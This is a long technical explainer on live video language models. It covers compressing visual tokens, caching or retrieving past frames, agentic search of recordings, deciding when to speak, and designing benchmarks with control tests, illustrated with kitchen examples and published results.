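The developers gave the same model either evenly spaced frames or these composites, with equal numbers of visual tokens. On three tests that ask when an event happens, the composites raised the average score from 35.5 to 45.2. On a fourth test, JumpScore, in which the model has to time every jump in 189 rope-skipping videos, they raised the score by 17.3 points. (The paper's abstract gives the JumpScore gain as 9.7 points, but the detailed results show that 9.7 is the average gain on the other three tests.) The advantage shrank as the number of tokens grew. On general questions about long recordings, the model scored about the same with either input, and evenly spaced frames were better for small, static details. A steady warning light on the oven, for example, adds almost nothing to the compressed video, so the model would see it only in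 the occasional complete picture.

The quota is also a problem for live use, because the software calculates it from the size of the whole video. A live version would have to set it in advance. *Video Codec-Guided Training-Free Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026) lists several related designs, including one built for live video, Mage-VL.

*CodecSight* (Zou, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) applies the compression data before the vision encoder, which saves part of the encoder's work too. The software drops patches that have moved less than half a pixel. Once a patch has moved, the software keeps the patches at that position until the next complete picture. The paper compares this method with FastV and FrameFusion, which choose tokens inside the language model. When all three kept half the visual tokens from surveillance footage, CodecSight's method cut the time to the first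 token to 33 per cent of the original, against 66 and 70 per cent for the others. It was slightly worse at spotting crimes and accidents, scoring 0.877 against 0.884 and 0.891 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods that work inside the language model can choose better because the model has already done some of its work, but they save less for the same reason.

### Keeping only part of the past

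Live systems usually keep only the latest stretch of video and drop the oldest frame whenever a new one comes in, an arrangement called a sliding window (*Spool*, 2026). The model in *StreamingVLM* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a running commentary on sports and keeps text for longer than video. Its cache holds the last 16 seconds of video, the latest 512 tokens of text and another 512 from the beginning of the session, including the instructions. The saved commentary gives the model a record of video that is no longer in the cache.

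Xu and colleagues tested StreamingVLM on 20 full games averaging just over two hours. GPT-5 compared its commentary with GPT-4o mini's and rated StreamingVLM's better in 66 per cent of cases. GPT-4o mini worked from separate 100-second clips, which probably put it at a disadvantage. When the researchers removed all past video from StreamingVLM's cache, its share of wins fell to 53 per cent. Keeping one second of video raised the share to 63 per cent and keeping four seconds raised it to 66 per cent, but keeping 32 seconds did no better than keeping 16 seconds. StreamingVLM kept up with eight frames per second on one H100.

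Sixteen seconds after an event, the model has only the text it generated about it. If that text doesn't mention salt, the model can't later determine whether the cook added any. The text itself is lost after two to three minutes of continuous speech, because the model keeps only 512 tokens. The method also needs training, which took about 128 days of H100 time.

*HERMES* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the layers of a language model use the cache differently. Early layers attend mostly to the newest tokens, while late layers pick out roughly one token per frame, however old the frame is. The method, which needs no training, therefore deletes tokens by age in the early layers, by attention in the late layers, and by a mixture of the two in between. Because the user's next question is unknown, it measures attention with a general-purpose prompt. It keeps about 4,000 video tokens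 per layer and condenses those it deletes from the late layers into summary tokens.

HERMES raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 73.3 to 79.4 per cent on StreamingBench, which tests models with questions asked while a video is playing. In a separate speed test, LLaVA-OneVision with HERMES began replying within 30 milliseconds of a question, whether it had seen 16 frames or 512. But on Video-MME, which uses complete recordings, HERMES lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 64.5 to 60.6 per cent.

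Deleting cache entries reduces memory use and attention computation, but the encoder and the language model must still process every new frame in full. In NVIDIA's camera system, cutting the history from 262,000 tokens to 4,000 would reduce the language model's work from 134 to about 14 trillion FLOP per second. The system needs no more than that when it processes separate ten-second chunks, so an operator who already uses chunks would save no computation.

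### Storing the past and retrieving what a question needs

ReKV, a method from 2025, moves the cache for older video to the computer's main memory or disk without deleting any entries. When a question arrives, it loads the entries that match the question best. Chen and colleagues report that its accuracy averaged 59.0 per cent on two sets of questions about video streams, compared with 53.3 per cent when it couldn't use storage outside the GPU.

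Searching and loading take time. *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists a delay to the first token of 0.25 seconds after 16 frames and 0.74 seconds after 256. ReKV can also make a model worse at describing the present. Zhang and colleagues tested it with LLaVA-OneVision on OVO-Bench, which has questions about both the current scene and earlier events. ReKV lowered the model's accuracy on the current scene from 63.1 to 57.3 per cent and raised its accuracy on earlier events only from 43.6 to 44.2 per cent.

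StreamingTOM makes the store smaller. It saves each frame's 50 tokens as a group, with four bits per number instead of 16, and labels the group with the average of its keys. When a question arrives, it compares the question with the labels and restores at most 12,000 tokens. For an hour of video at one frame every two seconds, the cache shrinks from 18.8 gigabytes to 1.2. On the same questions as ReKV, StreamingTOM averaged 55.8 per cent, so it recovered less than half of what ReKV gains from outside storage.

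Making the cache almost 16 times smaller reduces total memory use by much less. At 256 frames, StreamingTOM's peak memory use was only 1.2 times lower than that of LiveVLM, another retrieval method. The model's parameters account for most of the 16 to 19 gigabytes that StreamingTOM used. Even an uncompressed cache would take up only about 3 gigabytes at that point, so the saving matters more after an hour of video than after a few minutes.

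To test the side effects of retrieval, Shen and colleagues gave a model its usual recent frames plus the five earlier clips that best matched the question. Accuracy on two tasks about earlier events rose by an average of 6.6 points, but accuracy on the current scene fell by 4.9. Among the current-scene tasks, object recognition fell most, from 81.5 to 72.3 per cent, followed by reading text, from 94.0 to 85.9. They suspect that the extra clips draw attention away from the newest frames, though they haven't shown this. They recommend searching the history only when the recent frames don't contain the answer.

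According to *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild* (2026), most of these methods don't work with vLLM or SGLang, the software that many services use to run models efficiently for many users. CodecSight is an exception because Zou and colleagues built it on vLLM.

### Letting the model choose what to watch

On 1 September 2026, Google gave several Gemini Flash models an ability similar to that of a person skipping through an hour-long recording to find one step. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a loop in which the model requests part of a recording, examines it and decides whether to request more. The model can request frames, sound or a transcript, and can choose the frame rate. In the default mode, the model receives the whole recording at one frame per second.

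Doshi and Lučić report up to 88 per cent fewer tokens, up to 66 per cent lower cost and up to 7 per cent better accuracy. These maximums come from different tests, according to the results for each test that PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) took from Google's charts. All the figures are for Gemini 3.7 Flash at low resolution.

| Test | Tokens per question, default | Tokens per question, agentic | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, agentic |
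|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1H-VideoQA (long videos) | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| LVBench (long videos) | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Minerva (complex reasoning) | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7% | 79.0% |

The 88 per cent saving comes from the two tests with long videos. The 7 per cent gain is the relative improvement on Minerva, equivalent to 5.3 percentage points. The model used only 58 per cent fewer tokens on that test. Google chose and ran the tests. Ponder, a company that had already built its own search system on Gemini, reported finding as many of the relevant moments with about 3.5 times fewer input tokens.

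Cost falls less than the token count, probably because the model uses reasoning tokens to work out where to look. Google calls these thought tokens, and PPC Land points out that output tokens, including reasoning, cost more than input tokens. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, they cost five times as much. At that price, a 66 per cent cost saving on the first test would mean that about 22,000 of the 47,700 tokens were reasoning, if the default mode used hardly any. Google doesn't publish the number of reasoning tokens.

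The agentic mode needs a recording because the model must be able to jump to any point and look again. In a live stream, the model can't jump ahead, and the milk keeps rising while it searches. Google offers the mode only for uploaded files and YouTube videos.

Searching a recording can still help a live system that keeps a buffer, such as the last hour of video. When the cook asks "Did I add the salt?", the system uploads the recording and the model searches it. The camera recorded the pinch of salt at 30 frames per second, even if the live model received only one frame per second. At an assumed 4 megabits per second, an hour of recording takes up 1.8 gigabytes, compared with 416 gigabytes for the cache in NVIDIA's system. However, the model has to reprocess whatever it rewatches, which would take NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model about two seconds per minute of video on an H100 at 40 per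 cent utilisation.

Google hasn't published how long agentic answers take. In its guide, it warns that the first token may come slightly later on clips under five minutes, and recommends the default mode for urgent questions about such clips. If the cook remembers roughly when the salt went in, the developer can send just those minutes in the default mode, at a higher frame rate.

### Using a small model to wake a large one

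A search can't help with "Tell me when the milk starts to rise", because the event has to trigger the response. One solution is a cascade, in which a small model watches constantly and passes a short clip to a large model when it notices something. The average processing is:

**processing per second = watching + wake-ups per second × processing per wake-up**

The model with 100 billion active parameters needs 51.6 trillion FLOP per second to process one 258-token frame every second. A watcher with 2 billion parameters needs only 1.0 trillion. If the watcher checks once per second and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. For each one, the large model uses 516 trillion FLOP to process a ten-second clip. This adds an average of 5.2 trillion FLOP per second, bringing the total to 6.2 trillion. The cascade therefore needs about an eighth of the original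 processing, most of it for false alarms. If the watcher raised a false alarm in 10 per cent of checks, the cascade would save no processing.

The large model can't detect events that the watcher misses. If the watcher detects 90 per cent of real events and the large model correctly identifies 95 per cent of the clips it receives, the cascade catches 85.5 per cent of events. A more sensitive watcher would catch more events but cause more false alarms. The large model also has to stay in memory between wake-ups, where it takes up about 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a cascade saves the most when many kitchens share one large model.

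Dividing the work doesn't guarantee a quick reply. Dispider, a research system from 2025, separates watching from deciding when to respond, and uses a compact language model to condense the video. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, the delay before its first token grew from 0.49 seconds after 16 frames to 3.8 seconds after 256. The section "Making a model respond at the right moment" covers how models decide when to respond.

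### Whether elaborate memory beats the last few frames

Shen and colleagues also asked whether live systems need elaborate memory. Their baseline, SimpleStream, gives an ordinary model only the question and the last few frames, sampled once per second. With four frames, SimpleStream scored 67.7 per cent on OVO-Bench using Qwen3-VL, while HERMES, the best earlier streaming method in the comparison, scored 59.2 per cent using the older Qwen2.5-VL. The next table therefore compares the two methods on the same models. The Qwen3-VL results for HERMES come from Zhang and colleagues, who sampled two frames per second.

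| Model | Test | Last four frames | HERMES, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | OVO-Bench | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| | StreamingBench | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | OVO-Bench | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| | StreamingBench | 80.6% | 81.3% |

The four frames score clearly higher on OVO-Bench and slightly lower on StreamingBench. Shen and colleagues report higher scores on both tests, but the StreamingBench result depends on giving SimpleStream the newer model.

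The result for memory depends on how many frames the baseline gets. On the two OVO-Bench tasks that test recall most directly, HERMES averages 55.4 per cent with Qwen2.5-VL. Shen and colleagues credit it with a gain of 2.4 points because they compare it with a two-frame baseline, but it is 2.3 points behind the four-frame baseline, which scores 57.7. StreamForest, which organises the past into a tree of events, beats both baselines on recall with 61.9. It is 17 points behind the four-frame baseline on tasks about the current scene, though differences between the underlying models may explain part of that gap.

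Using a larger number of recent frames doesn't always help either. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the current scene fell from 81.4 per cent with four frames to 77.9 per cent with 16, but the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters, did best overall with 16.

For questions about the present, then, a buyer should start with a few recent frames and pay for more only if it gives better results with the same model. A cook who asks about the past needs a system that keeps some record of it, because four recent frames can't show salt that went into the soup seven minutes ago. A model that answers such a question correctly from those frames must be using later clues or guessing.

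### Why the savings don't multiply

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model reads 784 tokens per second and keeps the last minute in its cache. One supplier offers to drop three-quarters of the tokens after the encoder, and another offers to shorten the history to 15 seconds. The table shows the processing needed, in trillions of FLOP per second, calculated with the formula from "Calculating the processing needed per second of video".

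| Change | Parameters | Encoder | Attention | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 3.4 | 21.8 | 37.7 | – |
| A quarter of the tokens | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 4.8 times |
| 15 seconds of history | 12.5 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 1.8 times |
| Both | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 5.5 times |

Together, the two changes reduce the work by less than the product of their separate reductions, which is more than eightfold. A shorter history reduces only the attention computation, and dropping tokens has already removed most of that. Neither change affects the encoder, which accounts for half of the remaining work.

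Zou and colleagues measured the same effect. Their test system processed the last 40 seconds of video every eight seconds, so without any savings it processed each frame five times. Dropping still patches cut the time to first token to 0.36 of the original, and reusing the cache cut it to 0.38. If the two savings multiplied, using both would cut it to 0.14, but the measured figure was 0.19. Work that neither method shortens could explain the gap if it took about 12 per cent of the original time.

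As in NVIDIA's test of token removal, the number of cameras a machine can handle grows by less than the cut in FLOPs would imply. The complete CodecSight system cut FLOPs to 7 to 14 per cent of the original on three models, but the number of live streams rose only about threefold, from three to ten, three to nine and two to six. Accuracy fell by up to 4.6 points, depending on the model and the test.

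Savings multiply when they reduce separate factors of the same quantity. StreamingTOM stores 3.9 times fewer tokens and uses a quarter of the bits for each, so its cache is 15.7 times smaller. Some methods don't work together at all. When Xu and colleagues combined StreamingVLM with ReKV, the model often produced no output and lost every comparison with GPT-4o mini, because ReKV disrupted the cache arrangement they had trained the model on. A supplier who combines methods should therefore provide measurements of the combination.

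| Job | Method to try first | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a long recording | Agentic search | Events in parts the model doesn't open |
| Live questions about the current scene | The last few frames, uncompressed | Everything earlier |
| Live questions about earlier events | Recent frames, plus a search of a buffer or stored cache when needed | Events the search doesn't find; the answer also takes longer |
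| Running commentary | A short window of video and a longer one of text | Anything the model didn't mention |
| Alerts from one camera | A small model that wakes a large one | Events the small model overlooks |
| Many cameras with mostly still scenes | Dropping still patches and reusing the cache | Changes with little movement, such as a warning light |
| Control of a machine | The newest frames, with few tokens each | Small details and earlier events |

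## Making a model respond at the right moment

A model can process every frame quickly and with little compute, yet still fail to warn a user that milk is boiling over. Suppose someone props up a phone and says, "Count my push-ups aloud." A model that works in spoken turns replies "Ready", then waits for the user to speak again. The user doesn't speak while doing push-ups, so the model never starts counting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) also uses the push-up example and attributes the failure to the turn-based interface.

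Developers have tried three main designs: adding a separate detector, training the model to decide every second whether to speak, and letting the model alternate between input and output so quickly that the two effectively overlap.

### Adding a separate detector

Most commercial voice systems use a voice activity detector, a small program that treats a silence as the end of a turn. It works with any model without retraining. But waiting for that silence takes up much of the acceptable delay before a spoken answer, and the detector reacts only to sound.

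A visual detector can pick up events in the picture. *STRIDE* (2026) describes designs in which a small network checks each frame and signals whether to run a large model, as in the cascade in the previous section. Other systems respond when a signal such as a scene change meets a preset criterion, according to *OmniPro* (2026). A system that relies on scene changes could miss slowly rising milk, which changes little of the picture, but respond when someone switches on the kitchen light, which changes all of it.

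The developer also has to set a threshold. If it is too high, the system never speaks, and if it is too low, the system keeps repeating itself. *Proact-VL* (2026) adds that triggered answers tend to be long and slow. For example, a three-second comment on each push-up can't keep up with someone who does one every two seconds.

### Deciding every second

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Video Instruction Tuning*, built the decision about when to respond into the model itself. For each frame, their model, Streamo, predicts one of three states: silence, standby or response. They trained it on 465,000 examples, including live narration and time-sensitive questions. They dropped the external controller because, they argue, separating the decision from the answer makes it harder for the model to adapt when the scene changes quickly.

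The Streaming Harness, from *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild*, is software that calls a model once per second. The model outputs either a silence marker or a response marker followed by its answer. Its input includes up to 200 seconds of recent frames, plus text summaries that go back about 12 hours.

The software keeps each step short by adding new material only at the end of the context. An ordinary sliding window changes the start of the context every second, so the software can't reuse stored calculations. In a test on a two-hour sports broadcast, the sliding window took about four seconds per step on an H200 GPU, while the Streaming Harness stayed under one second throughout.

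Training such a model is difficult because silence is nearly always the right choice. *Beyond Answering* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 to 97 per cent of the decisions are "silent" in the training data for AURA 2.0, a model that can also start conversations. A model can do well on such data by never speaking. In *BLIP-Live* (Ranasinghe, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model trained without a correction for this imbalance stopped responding and scored zero.

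The Streaming Harness corrected for this by giving each response marker a weight of 1.5 in training and each repeated silence a weight of 0.8. On its own test, which scores both correctness and timing, the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 10.8 and the trained version averaged 45.8. Both used the same harness, so the gain came from training. GPT-5.4 scored 18.3, but it received only ten seconds of recent frames because of limits on its programming interface.

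With this design, the model has to run every second even when nothing happens, and, as with StreamDLM, the wait for the next decision can be too long for an urgent warning. Making so many decisions also makes false alarms likely. In a 12-hour day the model decides 43,200 times, so even one false alarm per thousand decisions would mean about 43 needless alerts.

### Alternating input and output in 200-millisecond steps

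Thinking Machines Lab presented TML-Interaction-Small on 11 May 2026. The model repeatedly takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and produces 200 milliseconds of output, which may be silence. It can therefore start, stop or change what it is saying five times per second, and it keeps watching while it talks. Nothing outside the model decides when a turn has ended. When counting push-ups, for example, it can say "seven" as the person comes up and then stay quiet until the next one.

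The model has 276 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the model has no large pretrained encoders for sound or images. A small network converts 40×40-pixel image patches directly into the form the main model uses. Thinking Machines trained these parts together from scratch.

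If each step included one frame of 480×480 pixels, the model would receive 144 patches per step, or 720 per second. Processing them with 12 billion active parameters would take about 17 trillion FLOP per second, only 0.9 per cent of an H100's FP8 peak. Memory is a bigger problem, since storing 276 billion parameters at one byte each takes at least four H100s. Steps of 144 patches are also too small to keep the chips busy, so an operator would have to combine several users' steps while meeting every 200-millisecond deadline.

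These deadlines limit the size of the model. Thinking Machines said it had already pretrained larger models but couldn't yet run them fast enough for this kind of interaction. The small model therefore passes difficult reasoning, web searches and other tool use to a slower model in the background, much as GPT-Live does for speech. Both models share context. If the cook asks what could replace cream in the sauce, the background model can look for an answer while the fast one keeps watching the milk.

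### Scoring early, late, wrong and needless responses

Suppose a test covers one hour in the kitchen, and the model decides once per second whether to speak. Ten events each call for a response within a particular second. The table compares three imaginary models. Accuracy is the share of the 3,600 seconds in which the model correctly speaks or stays silent, so an early or late response counts as two errors, one for speaking at the wrong time and one for staying silent when it should have spoken.

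| | Always silent | Talkative | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time and correct | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Early | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On time but wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No response | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Needless responses | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| **Accuracy** | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| **Precision** | – | 23% | 75% |
| **Recall** | 0% | 70% | 60% |
| **F1** | 0 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The silent model has higher accuracy than the talkative one, although it misses every event. Precision is the share of responses that were correct and on time, and recall is the share of events that received such a response. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The silent model has an F1 of zero, and the cautious model scores much higher than the talkative one.

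That ranking depends on how much a needless response matters compared with a missed event. The score in *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild*, called SW-F1, gives a missed event ten times the weight of a response at the wrong time:

**SW-F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + 0.2 × mistimed or needless + 2 × missed)**

Here "missed" means no correct answer arrived on time. The talkative model scores 14 ÷ (14 + 4.4 + 6) = 0.57 and the cautious one 12 ÷ (12 + 0.4 + 8) = 0.59, so they are nearly equal. This weighting could suit a fire alarm, but a cook who hears a needless remark every three minutes will probably switch the system off. A buyer who asks for the separate counts can choose weights that suit the job.

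Some scores barely change when a model responds needlessly. PAUC, the official score of the ProactiveVideoQA test, gives more credit for better and earlier answers within an acceptable time window. Responses outside the window and repeats inside it do not affect the score. Ranasinghe and colleagues showed the effect by removing the "hold" state that kept their model quiet after it had reported a continuing event. On one set of web videos, the number of responses rose from 978 to 2,840 and precision fell from 75.1 to 25.8 per cent, but PAUC only rose from 45.3 to 45.4.

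Ranasinghe and colleagues therefore combine PAUC with precision in a score called PAUC-F, calculated like F1. They also tuned one system for PAUC and another for PAUC-F, and showed the results to ten raters. On first-person videos, the system tuned for PAUC spoke 48 times as often as the test required, and the raters preferred the system tuned for PAUC-F 97 per cent of the time.

For an event that lasts a while, a test can compare time intervals instead. *Streaming Video Instruction Tuning* scores Streamo's timing by how much the predicted and actual intervals overlap. A common version of this score divides the overlap by the total time the two intervals cover. If the cook stirs from second 10 to second 20 and the model reports second 12 to second 22, the score is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67.

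### How TML-Interaction-Small performed

Thinking Machines ran the comparison with its rivals itself. It published some results as charts, and the figures below for counting and proactive answers come from a machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *Interaction Models*. Those figures need checking because the summary contains an error about turn-taking. It lists GPT-Realtime-2, at 1.18 seconds, as the fastest rival, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 0.57 seconds.

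| Task | TML-Interaction-Small | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reply when a speaker finishes | 0.40 s | 0.57 to 2.14 s for rivals |
| Answer questions about live video | 54.0% | 41.2 to 59.0% for rivals |
| Count repeated movements (RepCount-A) | 35.4 | 1.3 for the best rival |
| Answer when the evidence appears (ProactiveVideoQA) | 33.5 | 25.0 for silence |

The 0.40 seconds is the delay in spoken turns, equal to two of the model's steps, and doesn't measure how fast the model reacts to something it sees. At least one rival scored five percentage points higher on live video questions, so the model's advantage is more in timing than in understanding the picture.

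In the counting test, the model has to keep count of repeated exercises and similar movements as a video plays. The gap between 35.4 and 1.3 is what one would expect if the rivals were waiting for a turn to end before responding. Even so, 35.4 is a low score for a model whose developer presents counting push-ups as an example of its abilities.

In the proactive test, the user asks a question before the video has shown the answer, and the model has to reply once it can. A score of 33.5 is only 8.5 points above what a model would get for saying nothing. A model could reach it by giving perfect, immediate answers to about 11 of every 100 events and staying silent for the rest. Because the test uses PAUC, the score doesn't measure how often the model spoke needlessly.

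Another test uses the Charades collection of home videos to measure whether the model can mark when an action happens as the video plays. URIBurner's summary gives no result for it, but lists two new tests of when to speak, TimeSpeak and CueSpeak. The model scored 64.7 and 81.7 on them, compared with 4.3 and 2.9 for the best rival.

### Later releases and independent tests

Thinking Machines planned a limited preview of its interaction system within months and a wider release later in 2026. In July it released a different model, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), and still referred to the interaction system as "previewed". Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as TML-Interaction-Small. Its smaller version, Inkling-Small, is easy to confuse with TML-Interaction-Small, but test results for one don't apply to the other.

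Other developers have released similar systems. ByteDance launched SeedRealtime on 5 August 2026. ByteDance Seed's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026) describes it as a full-duplex model that combines sound, video and text in one design. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动发布SeedRealtime音视频全双工大模型，可实现边看边听边说实时交互* (2026), the model is available to all users of the Doubao app and needs no external turn detector. In ByteDance's own evaluation, human raters found about half as many pacing problems, such as interruptions and late replies, as with a chain of separate models. Zhao's *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) presents Gander, an open model that also pairs a fast part for conversation with a slower one for reasoning.

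In May, Thinking Machines Lab invited outside researchers to develop independent evaluations and offered grants of $100,000 (*Announcing Interactivity Research Grants*, 2026). *DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026), an independent test from October, covers 11 models but neither TML-Interaction-Small nor SeedRealtime. It classifies the response to each event as early, on time, late or missed, and assesses the content separately. Its six tasks include warning about mistakes, counting movements and adapting to interruptions. The table shows averages over all six.

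| Model | On time | Correct content | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 53.8% | 51.9% | 0.83 s |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus-Realtime | 41.4% | 47.1% | 0.74 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 40.6% | 56.4% | 0.88 s |
| Mage-VL (open) | 25.2% | 24.2% | 7.17 s |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (open, full-duplex) | 15.0% | 10.8% | 3.14 s |

The best model missed the right moment almost half the time, despite an average delay of less than a second. The average leaves out events a model never responded to, so a model can look fast while missing most of them. MiniCPM-o 4.5 came last of the five, so a full-duplex design doesn't guarantee good timing, though the model is also small, with 9 billion parameters.

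GPT-Realtime-2's score of 1.3 on Thinking Machines' counting test may partly reflect how Thinking Machines set up the test. In DIVE's counting task, which draws partly on the same family of exercise videos, GPT-Realtime-2.1 responded on time to 59.9 per cent of the movements, and 34.4 per cent of its responses were correct. The model versions and scoring differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

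Asking an ordinary model for a decision every second can work surprisingly well. In Ranasinghe and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5, an open model with 3 billion active parameters and no training for live video, scored 42.9 on PAUC-F when their software called it once per second. Training it on examples whose timing people had checked raised the score to 49.1. A live version of Gemini 2.5 scored 10.8 with its default settings, and zero on two of the four sets of videos. The per-second design is therefore a sensible first trial for anyone without access to a full-duplex video model.

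A model can speak needlessly without lowering any of the three DIVE scores in the table. GPT-Realtime-2.1 responded on time to every visible mistake in one task, but that doesn't show whether it kept quiet the rest of the time. A buyer can check this by showing a system an hour of ordinary cooking that needs no response and counting how often it speaks.

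## Testing whether a model understands what it watches

A model may speak at the right second and still be wrong about what happened. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of videos and questions with known answers, to measure how often models get the content right. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years, so a supplier can usually find one on which its model does well. Before relying on the score, a buyer needs to know whether the model had to watch the videos to get it, and whether those videos resemble footage from a kitchen.

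### Building a test for one job

If the cook wants to ask after dinner whether the salt went into the soup, the tester should film the real worktop from the camera's planned position and write questions about salt, pans and burners. A model's score on questions about film plots or lectures would be weak evidence of how well it can answer these.

The questions must also be ones that a model can't answer reliably without watching the video. Suppose the question is whether the cook adds salt, and the cook does so in 80 of 100 recordings. A model that always answers "yes" scores 80 per cent without watching. The tester can prevent this by filming each recipe twice, with and without the salt, and giving credit only when the model is right both times. The model that always answers "yes" then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25 per cent on average.

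A test should also show the model video the way it would receive it in use. In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 39.1 with up to 512 frames per video and 30.6 with 64. The videos averaged 10.4 minutes, so 64 frames were about ten seconds apart, and if someone took 0.6 seconds to add a pinch of salt, the action would fall between frames 94% of the time. For a live product, the tester has to play the video at normal speed, prevent the model from rewinding and reject answers that arrive after the deadline.

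People should then answer the same questions from the same footage. If they get only 70 per cent right, the camera may be in the wrong place or the questions may be unclear, and it would be unfair to expect a model to get 95 per cent.

A test with more questions can detect smaller differences. At around 70 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is about nine points either way with 100 questions and about five with 300. Reducing it to two points takes roughly 2,000 questions. These margins assume the questions are independent, but in the benchmarks Song and colleagues examined, 200 sampled questions typically had only as much variety as 32 distinct ones.

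Finally, the tester should sort the errors by cause. The model may never have received the frame with the salt, it may have mistaken the hand for one checking the heat, or the answer key may be wrong. Only mistaking the hand is a failure to understand the picture. Song and colleagues sorted the errors a model made when given 32 frames per video, and the table shows the results for four well-known benchmarks.

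| Benchmark | Errors examined | Protocol failures | Perception | Time | Space | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 53 | 40% | 19% | 13% | 0% | 69% |
| LVBench | 102 | 40% | 12% | 13% | 5% | 71% |
| Video-MMMU | 48 | 38% | 10% | 3% | 3% | 83% |
| StreamingBench | 62 | 31% | 16% | 30% | 2% | 51% |

Protocol failures appear to include cases in which the 32 frames missed the evidence or the answer key was faulty. The last four columns divide the remaining errors. Video-MME has only 32 of these errors, so small differences between the rows mean little. But a buyer who blamed the model for every wrong answer would have been mistaken in about a third of cases or more.

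### The control tests

In a control test, the tester repeats the questions after removing part of the model's input. If the score hardly falls, the model can answer them about as well without that part.

| Control | What the model receives | What the result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The possible answers, without the question | Wording that gives the answer away |
| No video | The question and options | Questions that general knowledge can answer |
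| Single frame | One picture | Questions that don't depend on several moments |
| Shuffled frames | All the frames, in random order | Questions that don't depend on the order of events |
| No subtitles or sound | The frames alone | Answers that come from speech instead of pictures |

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) turns two of these controls into measures. The multi-frame gain is a model's accuracy with the full video minus its accuracy with a single frame, and the order gain is its full-video accuracy minus its accuracy with shuffled frames.

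A hypothetical test on kitchen videos has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. A model scores 45 per cent without the video, 55 with one frame, 66 with shuffled frames and 70 with the full video. Of its 45 points above guessing, the model earns 20 without the video, ten from a single frame, 11 from seeing more frames in any order, and four from seeing them in the correct order. Its supplier could truthfully advertise 70 per cent accuracy on video questions, although the video added only 25 points.

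Details of the set-up can spoil a control. Some models behave oddly when they get a single frame without a timestamp, so *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* keeps the timestamp in its single-frame test. When a tester shuffles frames, though, a model could use time labels like Qwen3-VL's to work out the original order if the labels move with the frames. A clock in the picture could help it in the same way.

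*Watch, Don't Glance* (2026) tests whether models use the order of video frames. Its researchers showed three models the same 16 frames of computer-generated videos, once in order and once shuffled. Shuffling lowered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score by 10.6 points and Gemma-4-31B's by 10.1. Without questions about the on-screen clock, the drops were still 9.9 and 8.9 points. On questions about motion, they were larger, at 12.5 and 13.2 points. The smaller Gemma-4-12B dropped only 1.5 points, but it scored just 15.4 with the frames in order, so its score had little room to fall. The researchers caution that a drop near zero doesn't prove that a model ignores time.

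Results from tests that remove sound and subtitles need to be interpreted differently, because speech is a legitimate part of most videos. If a cook says "now the salt", a model can reasonably use that as evidence that the salt went in. A kitchen camera without a microphone wouldn't record those words, so scores from the pictures alone are more useful to someone buying one.

### A benchmark that a model could pass without watching

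ExAct is a benchmark that tests how well models judge people's physical skills. For each question, the model watches a video and picks the correct expert comment from five options. Song and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only the five comments, without the question or the video. It picked the correct comment for 240 of 300 questions, compared with about 60 expected from random guessing.

One question about a basketball shot shows how this was possible. Four of the comments refer to a "player" and explain why the advice would help, while the correct one refers to a "participant" and gives no reason. Someone who knows nothing about basketball could spot the odd one out. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which received frames from the videos, scored at most five points higher than Claude did without them.

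Song and colleagues ran controls like this on 115 multiple-choice benchmarks. They count a benchmark as broken when a shortcut scores within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the video. Seventeen broke when the model had only the answer options, 13 more when it also had the question, and another five when it could learn from the answers to other questions. A further 27 broke with a single frame or written descriptions of the frames, and 15 with shuffled frames or a short section of the video. The remaining 38 did not break under any of these controls.

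Of the 115 tests, 35 broke before the model had seen any of the video. A model may still score poorly on some of these without watching, because a test can also break by being too hard. If Gemini barely beats guessing with the video, a model without it will easily come within five points of Gemini's score. The paper notes that breaks on options alone are especially common where Gemini's score is close to chance. A test that hard for Gemini may be free of giveaways, but it still can't show that a model has understood anything.

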